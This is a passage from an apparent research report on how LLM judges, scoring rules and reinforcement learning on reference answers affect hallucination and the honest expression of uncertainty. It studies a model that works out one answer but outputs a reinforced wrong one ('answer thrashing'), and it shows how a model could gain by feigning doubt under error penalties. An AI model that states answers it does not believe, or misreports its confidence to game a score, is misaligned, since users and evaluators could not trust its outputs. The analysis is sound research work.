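*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this bias with the EMBER benchmark. The researchers took answers to factual questions that people had already marked right or wrong, and had GPT-4o insert common expressions of doubt such as "I'm not sure". People then checked that the edited answers read naturally. The substance of each answer stayed the same, so a judge given the reference answer should have reached the same verdicts.

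Some judges accepted fewer correct answers when they were hedged. Of 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged, which makes *d* about a fifth. The acceptance rate for Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers with the hedges than without them. The wording may explain some of the rejections, because a judge could easily mistake one of the inserted phrases, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", for a refusal.

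The best-known result comes from a different test, in which Llama-3-70B chose between responses by GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time. This rate fell to 22.8% when the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's responses and left GPT-3.5-turbo's unchanged.

Part of this drop is defensible. The researchers added doubt whether or not GPT-4o had reason for it. One example in the benchmark gives 53 as the first prime after 50 but adds that the writer is not sure. A sensible reader choosing between two correct answers would pick the one without the hedge. But the same judge also made clear mistakes. When one response was correct and the other incorrect, it chose the correct one 88.5% of the time if neither was hedged, and 72.0% if only the correct one was.

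Hedging barely changed the accuracy of people given the same task as the judges. Nine annotators graded 100 answers against references, with three annotators grading each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is small, but an effect as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up.

### Whether newer judges do the same

Recent judges choose a hedged correct answer over a confident false one much more reliably than earlier ones. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, built 500 pairs in which the correct answer used phrases like "it is possible that" and the incorrect one was presented as definitively established. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs, Google's small Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. There are no scores for the same pairs without this wording, so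 the judges may have made some of the errors because they didn't know the correct answer. Tone can therefore account for errors in at most 1% of pairs for Claude and about 7 to 8% for the other two models.

Adding a warning about confident phrasing to the prompt raised the two lower scores to about 96%. The gain is weaker evidence for the warning than it seems, because the hedged answer was always correct and a judge that simply favored hedges would have scored 100%.

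Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, compared more judges and did measure each one before and after the change. They had a model make the better of two responses less assertive and the worse one more assertive, then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
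| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% |

Prometheus-7B's developers trained it specifically to judge, so special training does not prevent the bias. These figures could be too high or too low. Some verdicts would flip after any rewording, which makes the bias look larger. But Zhou and colleagues discarded pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the original human preference, which may have removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead a judge.

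Both newer studies ask judges to choose between two responses. GPT-4o was already fairly good at that in EMBER, where its accuracy fell only from 93.3% to 88.3% when only the correct response was hedged. It did worst when it graded single answers against a reference, which is how most factual benchmarks work, and neither newer study repeats that test. These results therefore don't show whether the strongest current judges have improved there too, though it's reasonable to expect that they have.

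Reward models are still biased against hedged answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" or similar words before an answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in preferring it to an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct answer to the hedged one. Users would want the opposite, since a wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning.

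Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the activity differed, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The corrected models tended to prefer the direct version when they could identify the right answer and the hedged version when they couldn't.

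The bias probably began with the human preferences used to train reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this case, citing studies in which raters disliked expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. EMBER's annotators showed no such bias, but they had the reference answer, and people without one have to rely more on how an answer sounds.

### Whether a judge should distrust a hedge

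A judge with no other way to tell whether an answer is right has some reason to mark it down for hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones.

This defense doesn't apply to a judge with a reference, which can check the answer against it. The defense is also weak in practice because models hedge inconsistently. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no warning. Hedging scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Penalizing hedges would make this worse, since a model could raise its score by dropping the warnings it does give.

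### When users want a guess

There is a reasonable case for binary grading, because people often want a best guess. Someone trying to identify a plant from a description would rather have a likely name to look up than be told the model isn't certain. When a guess is easy to check, as with a software patch the user can test, a wrong one may waste only a little time. Kalai and colleagues agree that the harm from an error depends on the situation, and contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. They also concede that ordinary tests resemble real use in that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

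This is a good argument for asking models to guess, but a weaker one for grading a guess the same as a known fact. The person with the plant needs a name and a warning that it may be wrong. Binary grading gives no credit for the warning, and a biased judge may take away the point for the name.

Abstaining can also be a way to avoid effort or hide how little a model knows. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. Even GPT-5-mini's caution meant withholding about 6 correct answers per hundred questions. Accuracy measures something users need, and a test that gave too much credit for abstaining would encourage models to give up on hard problems they could have solved. The SimpleQA results suggest that accuracy and the error rate both matter.

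### How much to blame the grading

Grading cannot explain why models have false beliefs or gaps in their knowledge to begin with. Mohsin and colleagues list grading as one of four sources of hallucination, alongside theoretical limits, faulty or incomplete training data, and the tension between creative and factual writing. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

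Much of the paper by Kalai and colleagues is about an earlier cause of errors. A language model first learns to predict text, and it can't work out facts that follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should be expected to state false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to answer only if it knew, and in ten trials it said 2 or 3. The mistake probably came from how the model processes text rather than from a willingness to guess. Language models process text in chunks longer than a letter, which makes letters hard to count, and a later DeepSeek model that spelled the word out got it right.

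The incentive explains only why a model that could recognize its own doubt answers anyway. Even for this behavior, the evidence that benchmarks are responsible is mostly an argument about what developers would do if they followed the scores. Developers do not always follow them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and this happened while most benchmarks were still binary.

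They also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained is deliberately crude. It doesn't account for how serious an error is, and it has no category for hedged answers, answers that omit a doubtful detail, or questions back to the user. Their proposed remedy, showing the model a rubric with the penalties for errors, addresses the choice between answering and abstaining, but it would not by itself stop a judge from marking down an answer for saying "probably".

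## Scoring rules that give credit for uncertainty

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance exam, deducted a quarter point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. A student guessing blindly would gain a point one time in five and lose a quarter point the other four times, so guessing earned nothing on average.

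Kalai and colleagues trace the rule for machines to a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow. A machine should reject an input, rather than label it, whenever the probability of its best label falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

On a test of questions and answers, let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. A model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

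$$E[\text{answer}] = p - L(1-p)$$

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

The correctness threshold t is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. The SAT's quarter-point penalty for a wrong answer gives t = 0.2, the chance that a blind guess among five options is correct.

The table applies four penalties to the invented 100-question test from the discussion of binary grading. The three models have identical knowledge and differ only in how sure they must be before they answer.

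| Penalty L | Threshold t | Answers everything | Answers if at least 50% sure | Answers if at least 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63 | 60 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 26 | 50 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −48 | 30 | 42 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −270 | −30 | 30 |

The boldest model scores highest only when errors carry no penalty. The most cautious model is slightly behind at L = 1 and scores highest from L = 3 upward.

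An evaluator can create the same incentives without negative numbers by giving 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scores of 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). Deducting 3 points for an error therefore has the same effect as giving 75% credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prefer partial credit because it is easier to understand.

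The right value of L depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so no formula can supply it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, and any L above 0 fits that ranking.

### Asking for a number

An error penalty distinguishes only between confidence above and below one threshold. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, and both are scored the same way. Proper scoring rules also take into account how confident the model is. The model reports a confidence along with its answer, and it gets the highest expected score by reporting the confidence it really has.

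The best-known example comes from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Let *q* be the reported confidence, and let *g* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Written so that higher is better, the Brier score is

$$B = 1 - (q - g)^2$$

If the true probability of being right is *p*, the expected score works out to

$$E[B] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The model controls only the last term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question. The table compares the Brier score with a simpler rule, which gives a score of *q* for a right answer and 1 − *q* for a wrong one.

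| Reported confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected score under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its confidence honestly. Under the simpler rule, it does best by claiming certainty, even though that rule also seems to reward confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones.

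The Brier score shares a gap with the calibration error in Humanity's Last Exam, because a false answer given with 0% confidence earns full marks. Error penalties suggest a repair. Take the version that pays t for abstaining, and grade one response at every threshold from 0 to 1, treating it as an answer wherever *q* is above t and as an abstention elsewhere. The average over all thresholds is

$$\int_0^q g\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = \frac{g + B}{2}$$

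which is halfway between ordinary accuracy and the Brier score. It still rewards an honest *q*, but a false answer with 0% confidence now earns only half as much as a right answer with full confidence.

### Telling the model the rule

Evaluators have usually applied error penalties without stating them in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the question itself. They also argue for adding these rubrics to the tests that developers already follow, since few people look at separate hallucination tests.

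Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer who follows the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and says "I don't know" if they don't. They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the method and then with it.

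| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

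The method lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for all four models, so a team that judged by accuracy would reject it. The score at L = 1 is the share right minus the share wrong, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. Grok 4's wrong answers fell from 47% of the questions to 15%, while its accuracy fell by 13 points. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. Only about a fifth to a third of the answers the method withheld would have been right, depending on the model.

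With the rule stated, the method raised every score in the table, and it also helped at L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 0, the rubric requires the model always to answer, so when its two answers differed, Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better one instead of abstaining. The one- or two-point gains in accuracy at L = 0 come from that different procedure. They show that a developer can keep a method like this without losing accuracy, provided the rubric specifies when to guess.

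The second column also shows that a penalty favors the method even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Telling the model gives it a chance to adjust. Without the method, being told about the penalty raised Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 0, telling Claude Opus 4.5 that it could guess raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, which closed most of the gap with the two models above it. Its accuracy on the ordinary questions was lower largely because it declined to answer.

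With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly as much as they should have. Without the method, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the rubric made an answer worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Stating the rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model can apply the rule well only if it also estimates its chance of error accurately.

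### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. This is a serious objection, and their own table supports it. Grok 4's figure is 0.22 with the rule stated, but few users will state it. Its figure of 0.02 without the rule is closer to what most users get.

Someone other than the user can state the threshold. For example, a company that builds a medical assistant on top of a language model could include a threshold in its standing instructions to the model. A model with a proven ability to follow such instructions would be more useful to that company than one with a fixed level of caution.

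Stating the rule doesn't help a person who types a question into a general chatbot. To cover that case, a test has to apply a penalty without stating it, and the evaluator has to choose the penalty. That choice can determine which model wins. In the invented test, the most cautious model lost at L = 1 and won at L = 3. It's fair for a model to lose points for misjudging how much an error matters to the person asking, but harder to justify taking points off because it failed to guess the evaluator's penalty. Using both kinds of test seems best, with stated rules to measure whether a model can control its guessing and unstated ones to measure what it does by default.

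### Penalties in published scores

Most evaluators who penalize wrong answers use L = 1. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report published with the model. The score gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. They doubt that the resulting 50% threshold suits every question but consider it arguably better than the usual threshold of zero.

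The most prominent score of this kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 44 on the same version of the test.

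A revised version with 3,000 questions followed in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered in part. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. Ranking by accuracy would put Fable 5.1 about nine points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Fable 5.1 gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

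High accuracy can also outweigh frequent errors at L = 1. When an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, set a record on the test in June 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed the score to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, because a model can lower it by declining to answer. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

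The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%, instead of using the net score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). As a result, a model can lose index points by answering one more question correctly. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and leaves 10 blank. It earns 6.8 index points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 in total. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had left blank, it earns 6.9 points for accuracy, but only 5 × (1 − 22/31) = 1.45 for avoiding hallucination, because its 22 errors are now a larger share of the questions it did not get right. Its total falls to 8.35, even though its net score rises by a point.

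Artificial Analysis has also adapted an existing test, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Another of its rankings, the Decision Index, includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is harsher on errors. Under Artificial Analysis's methodology, even a memo that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This gives a model good reason to leave doubtful claims out of a document. But it is not an error penalty in the sense used here, because a model that submits nothing also scores 0 and so loses nothing by attempting a task it is likely to get wrong.

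### Scoring a model's whole spread of belief

All the scores so far are based on a single answer. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that the probabilities a model assigns to the other possible responses matter too. Suppose two models each give 40% probability to the correct option on a multiple-choice question. One puts nearly all the remaining probability on wrong options, while the other puts 39% on "I don't know" and 21% on wrong options. Burns regards the second as safer, but both get the same accuracy score.

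Burns's Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) can. With a weight of 1 on the correct option and L on the wrong ones, it is

$$\text{DCS} = (p_c - L\,P_w)(1 - p_{\text{IDK}})$$

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability on the correct option, *P<sub>w</sub>* the total on the wrong options and *p*<sub>IDK</sub> the probability on "I don't know". At L = 1, the first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19 and the second scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. A model that puts no probability on "I don't know" does better than abstaining only if its confidence is above L/(1 + L), the same threshold as before.

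Burns used the score to test six small models on 12 benchmarks. On six of them, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678. The number of answer options partly explains the low scores. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options and "I don't know" scores 0 if there are two options and −0.32 if there are four. Those six benchmarks all offer at least four options, while the models scored close to zero on most of the two-option benchmarks.

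DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, which is a weakness if developers optimize for it. Suppose a model's internal probabilities of being correct are 60% for option A and 40% for option B. If it reports those probabilities, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it claims to be certain of A, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Burns's defense is that the answer to a factual question is fixed, unlike tomorrow's weather, so there is no true frequency for the model to report, and that the aim is trustworthy behavior. But a model can be uncertain about a settled fact, and a user would want to know whether its confidence in an answer is 60% or 99%. DCS also needs the model's internal probabilities for each option, which outsiders can't always get.

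### Scoring words of doubt

Most people express doubt in words, and a scoring rule could in principle give credit for "probably" or "I think". The rule would have to specify how much confidence each phrase expresses. Models might use these phrases differently from people, but that would not be a problem if each model used them consistently.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They asked each question repeatedly and measured a model's confidence in a statement as the share of its other responses that did not contradict it. They defined what a phrase meant for a model as the model's average confidence across all the statements in which it used that phrase.

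Within one dataset, the averages predicted confidence on new questions fairly well, with a typical error between 0.08 and 0.16. Across datasets the error was larger for every model, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Under the Brier score, misjudging confidence by 0.26 adds about 0.07 to the penalty, not much less than the 0.09 added by reporting 100% confidence instead of 70%.

The models also used different phrases at similar levels of confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the confidence behind different phrases varied by only about 8% of its average. This makes the low error within a dataset less impressive, because if every phrase means nearly the same thing, any of them will predict confidence about equally well. Most models seemed to rank their phrases consistently across datasets, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation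 fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not for every model.

An evaluator could therefore distinguish hedged answers from plain ones, but should not treat "probably" and "possibly" as two points on a scale. However, a model can repeat the same falsehood every time it is asked, so the confidence Liu and Cohan measured is not the chance of being right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedging was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model for a percentage at least avoids having to translate words into probabilities.

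### What a penalty does to a wrong key

All of these rules still trust the reference. If it is wrong, an error penalty costs a correct answer L points on top of the one it deserved. A perfect model that answers everything scores

$$(1-e) - L\,e = 1 - (1+L)\,e$$

where *e* is the key error rate.

| Key error rate | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
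| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores no better at L = 9 than a model that never answers. If 25% are wrong, the same happens at L = 3. Roughly 25% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam had a repairable fault that affected scores.

A model that anticipates this will withhold answers it knows. Suppose it is 95% sure of its answer, expects 10% of the references to be wrong, and has no reason to think its errors are correlated with theirs. Its answer and the reference are both right with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Both could also make the same mistake, which adds at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 to the chance of a match. That chance is therefore at most 86%, below the 90% threshold for L = 9. Answering has an expected score of at most 0.86 − 9 × 0.14 = −0.40, while "I don't know" scores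 0.

By this report's standard of honesty, "I don't know" is a false statement here, because the model is 95% sure of its answer. A rule meant to reward honest doubt therefore rewards the model for feigning doubt. Proper scoring rules have a similar flaw. A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the chance that its answer matches the key, so a model that is 95% sure of its answer does best to report 86% or less. That figure may predict the model's mark well, but it misleads readers about how sure the model is.

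Grader errors have the same effect. At the 14% rejection rate that Huang and colleagues found, a model that is certain of every answer has only an 86% chance of having each one marked as a match, even if the answer key has no errors.

Few current models are likely to reason this way, since they would need to estimate how unreliable the test is. A model that doesn't will answer and be penalized, which makes it look overconfident. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, which could lower a model's score by up to 0.30 at a penalty of L = 9 and 0.12 at L = 3. A slightly negative score at L = 9 would therefore be weak evidence of overconfidence, while one at L = 3 is harder to attribute to errors in the answer key.

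A sensible penalty thus depends on the quality of the answer key as well as the harm an error does. A model that knows the answer scores better on average by responding than by abstaining only if the combined rate of key and grader errors is below 1/(1 + L), which is 50% at L = 1 but only 10% at L = 9. AA-Omniscience is fairly safe by this measure because it uses L = 1. A language model wrote its original questions from authoritative sources, and Artificial Analysis later revised some as ambiguous or erroneous, but for each bad reference per hundred questions, a correct model loses only two points, compared with ten at L = 9. High penalties suit questions that experts have checked individually. On a test like the original FrontierMath, where 42% of the problems turned out to need correction or removal, high penalties could have given a negative score to a model that solved every problem.

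## What training on reference matches does to honesty

A scoring rule affects which model ranks first. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it also affects how the model behaves, so the model can learn recurring errors from mistakes in the answer key or the grading.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a matcher gives each answer *i* a reward *R<sub>i</sub>*. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

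$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the effect. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if it scores above the average for answers to the same question.

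### One wrong key

Suppose the area of a triangle is 24, but the answer key lists 48. A model attempts the problem eight times and answers 24 seven times and 48 once. The rewards are seven 0s and a 1, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The answer 48 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each 24 gets −0.38. With a correct key, the advantages would have been −2.65 and +0.38 respectively, so the wrong key reverses their signs and trains the model toward the wrong answer.

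The table shows how the advantages change as the error spreads.

| Attempts answering 48 | Advantage of each 48 | Advantage of each 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts give 24, they all earn 0, so there is no difference in reward to learn from and the wrong key does no harm. The key can reinforce only an error that the model already makes sometimes. A model that answers 48 once in a hundred attempts will do so in about 8% of groups of eight. Training usually goes through the questions several times, and each match makes the next one more likely.

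Developers often discard questions that give no training signal. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, kept only questions that a model got right in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. This is sensible if the references are right. But a question with a wrong reference also passes the filter if the model sometimes matches that reference, because it looks like a hard question the model is beginning to solve. The filter does remove questions whose wrong references the model never matches, but those would have been harmless.

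By the same arithmetic, an abstention can never have a positive advantage under binary grading, even when the key is correct. Suppose that one of eight attempts at a hard question is right, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". The right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training discourages the abstentions as strongly as the false answers. If no attempt is right, all eight get 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages abstaining.

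### Answer thrashing

The numbers 24 and 48 come from a real case, although the seven-to-one split is invented. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reproduces part of the model's reasoning about the area of a triangle. The model calculates that the area is 24 but keeps writing 48 as the answer. Its reasoning identifies the mistake, and includes a complaint in capital letters and a suggestion that a demon has possessed it. The final response derives 24 and then gives 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". The problem had a wrong label in training, so 48 received a higher reward.

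Anthropic's researchers then traced the 48 to a feature inside the model that promotes that answer and was already active while the model was reading the problem. Another tool, which translates internal activity into text, produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorized the answer rather than miscalculated.

In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and about 70% less often in that model's training than in Opus 4.6's. That would put Opus 4.6 at around 0.03%. The model usually recovers and gives the right output, but it occasionally gives up and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic also revised its explanation of thrashing, which it had attributed to wrong labels, after finding the same behavior with other memorized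 sequences, such as variable names in code. Thrashing therefore doesn't always mean that a label is wrong.

If honesty means saying what one believes, the final 48 is a failure of honesty, because the model had just worked out and written that the answer was 24. The case shows that rewarding a model for matching a key can lead it to give a different answer from the one it works out. But it is poor evidence of deception, because the model complained openly about the mismatch and left working that contradicted its answer, which a model trying to mislead someone would presumably avoid. The model had also practiced on this same problem, so the transcript doesn't show that it would favor an annotator's mistake on a new problem.

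The low frequency of thrashing is only mildly reassuring, because thrashing happens while a memorized answer conflicts with a sound calculation. A model that had fully learned 48 would give that answer without wavering, perhaps with an argument to support it, and nobody would count the transcript as thrashing.

### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

In general, whether wrong labels harm a model depends partly on whether the errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes noisy rewards by two rates, the chance of rejecting a right answer and the chance of accepting a wrong one. Suppose a matcher reverses 40% of its verdicts at random. Right answers are still rewarded 60% of the time and wrong answers 40%, so the reward favors right answers on average. Zhu and Kang cite an earlier study in which a model improved even though 40% of verdicts were reversed at random.

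A wrong key is different because it affects every attempt at the question in the same way. The answer 24 scores 0 each time, so more attempts will not average the error out. The model can still improve overall if what it learns from questions with correct keys outweighs what it learns from those with wrong keys.

Rahman and colleagues tested this by replacing correct references with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. They trained several small Qwen and Llama models, usually on 2,048 questions, and changed up to 90% of the references. With up to 30% of the references wrong, most models did about as well on standard tests as with none wrong. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. The Llama models did worse once half the references were wrong, and so did the Qwen models on graph puzzles, which were probably rare in their original training data.

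Zhu and Kang concluded that wrong labels are destructive. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels that were all wrong, its accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was 8.5% to 10% lower than with correct labels. The loss was already 1.5% with 10% of the labels wrong, and it grew as more were wrong. Five modified algorithms did not solve the problem, as all of them remained 3.1% to 7.3% behind ordinary GRPO with correct labels when half their labels were wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) explains why one standard correction for bad labels is unsuitable here. The correction estimates how often one label gets swapped for another, which requires a fixed list of labels, but the answer to a mathematics problem could be almost anything.

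Zhu and Kang also rechecked the data behind an earlier claim that a model could learn nearly as well from entirely wrong labels as from correct ones. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference gave only one. In other cases the matcher failed to recognize an equivalent form. These errors in the reference and matcher skewed the earlier study's estimate of the effect of wrong labels.

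The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rahman and colleagues mainly asked whether a model still improved on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it fell short of a model trained on correct labels. A model can improve and still fall short, partly because some of the improvement doesn't depend on correct answers. Zhu and Kang's model did no better when all its labels were wrong than when it was rewarded only for putting its final answer in the expected format. A loss of 1.5% would also be easy to miss on a graph of several training runs.

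Rahman and colleagues, like the earlier study, chose their wrong labels from answers that did not match the reference, so some of those labels may also have been right. Their mathematics questions came from Skywork-OR1, where Huang and colleagues found that rule-based matchers reject many correct answers.

The most realistic evidence comes from BIRD, a set of training examples with human errors. Each example pairs a question in ordinary language with a database query that should answer it. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of the examples and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected examples. On a test that others had independently corrected, the models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. Training on mostly wrong labels therefore reduces accuracy a lot, even in large models,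 though a few percent of wrong labels probably reduces it little.

### Unlearning "I don't know"

Binary grading discourages abstention even when the reference answers are correct, because abstaining gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt succeeds. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on factual questions with binary grading as the reward, and both stopped abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B had abstained on 32.5% of the questions before training. Its share of right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its share of wrong answers rose more, from 44.5% to 63.0%.

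Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, gave fewer false answers after training. It had abstained on only 6% of the questions before training, and its accuracy rose enough, from 38.7% to 56.3%, to reduce its false answers from 55.3% to 43.7%. The reward does the most harm to a model that already abstains often.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied questions that have no definite answer in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition problems so that nobody could solve them. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the answer could also be 21 or 37. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

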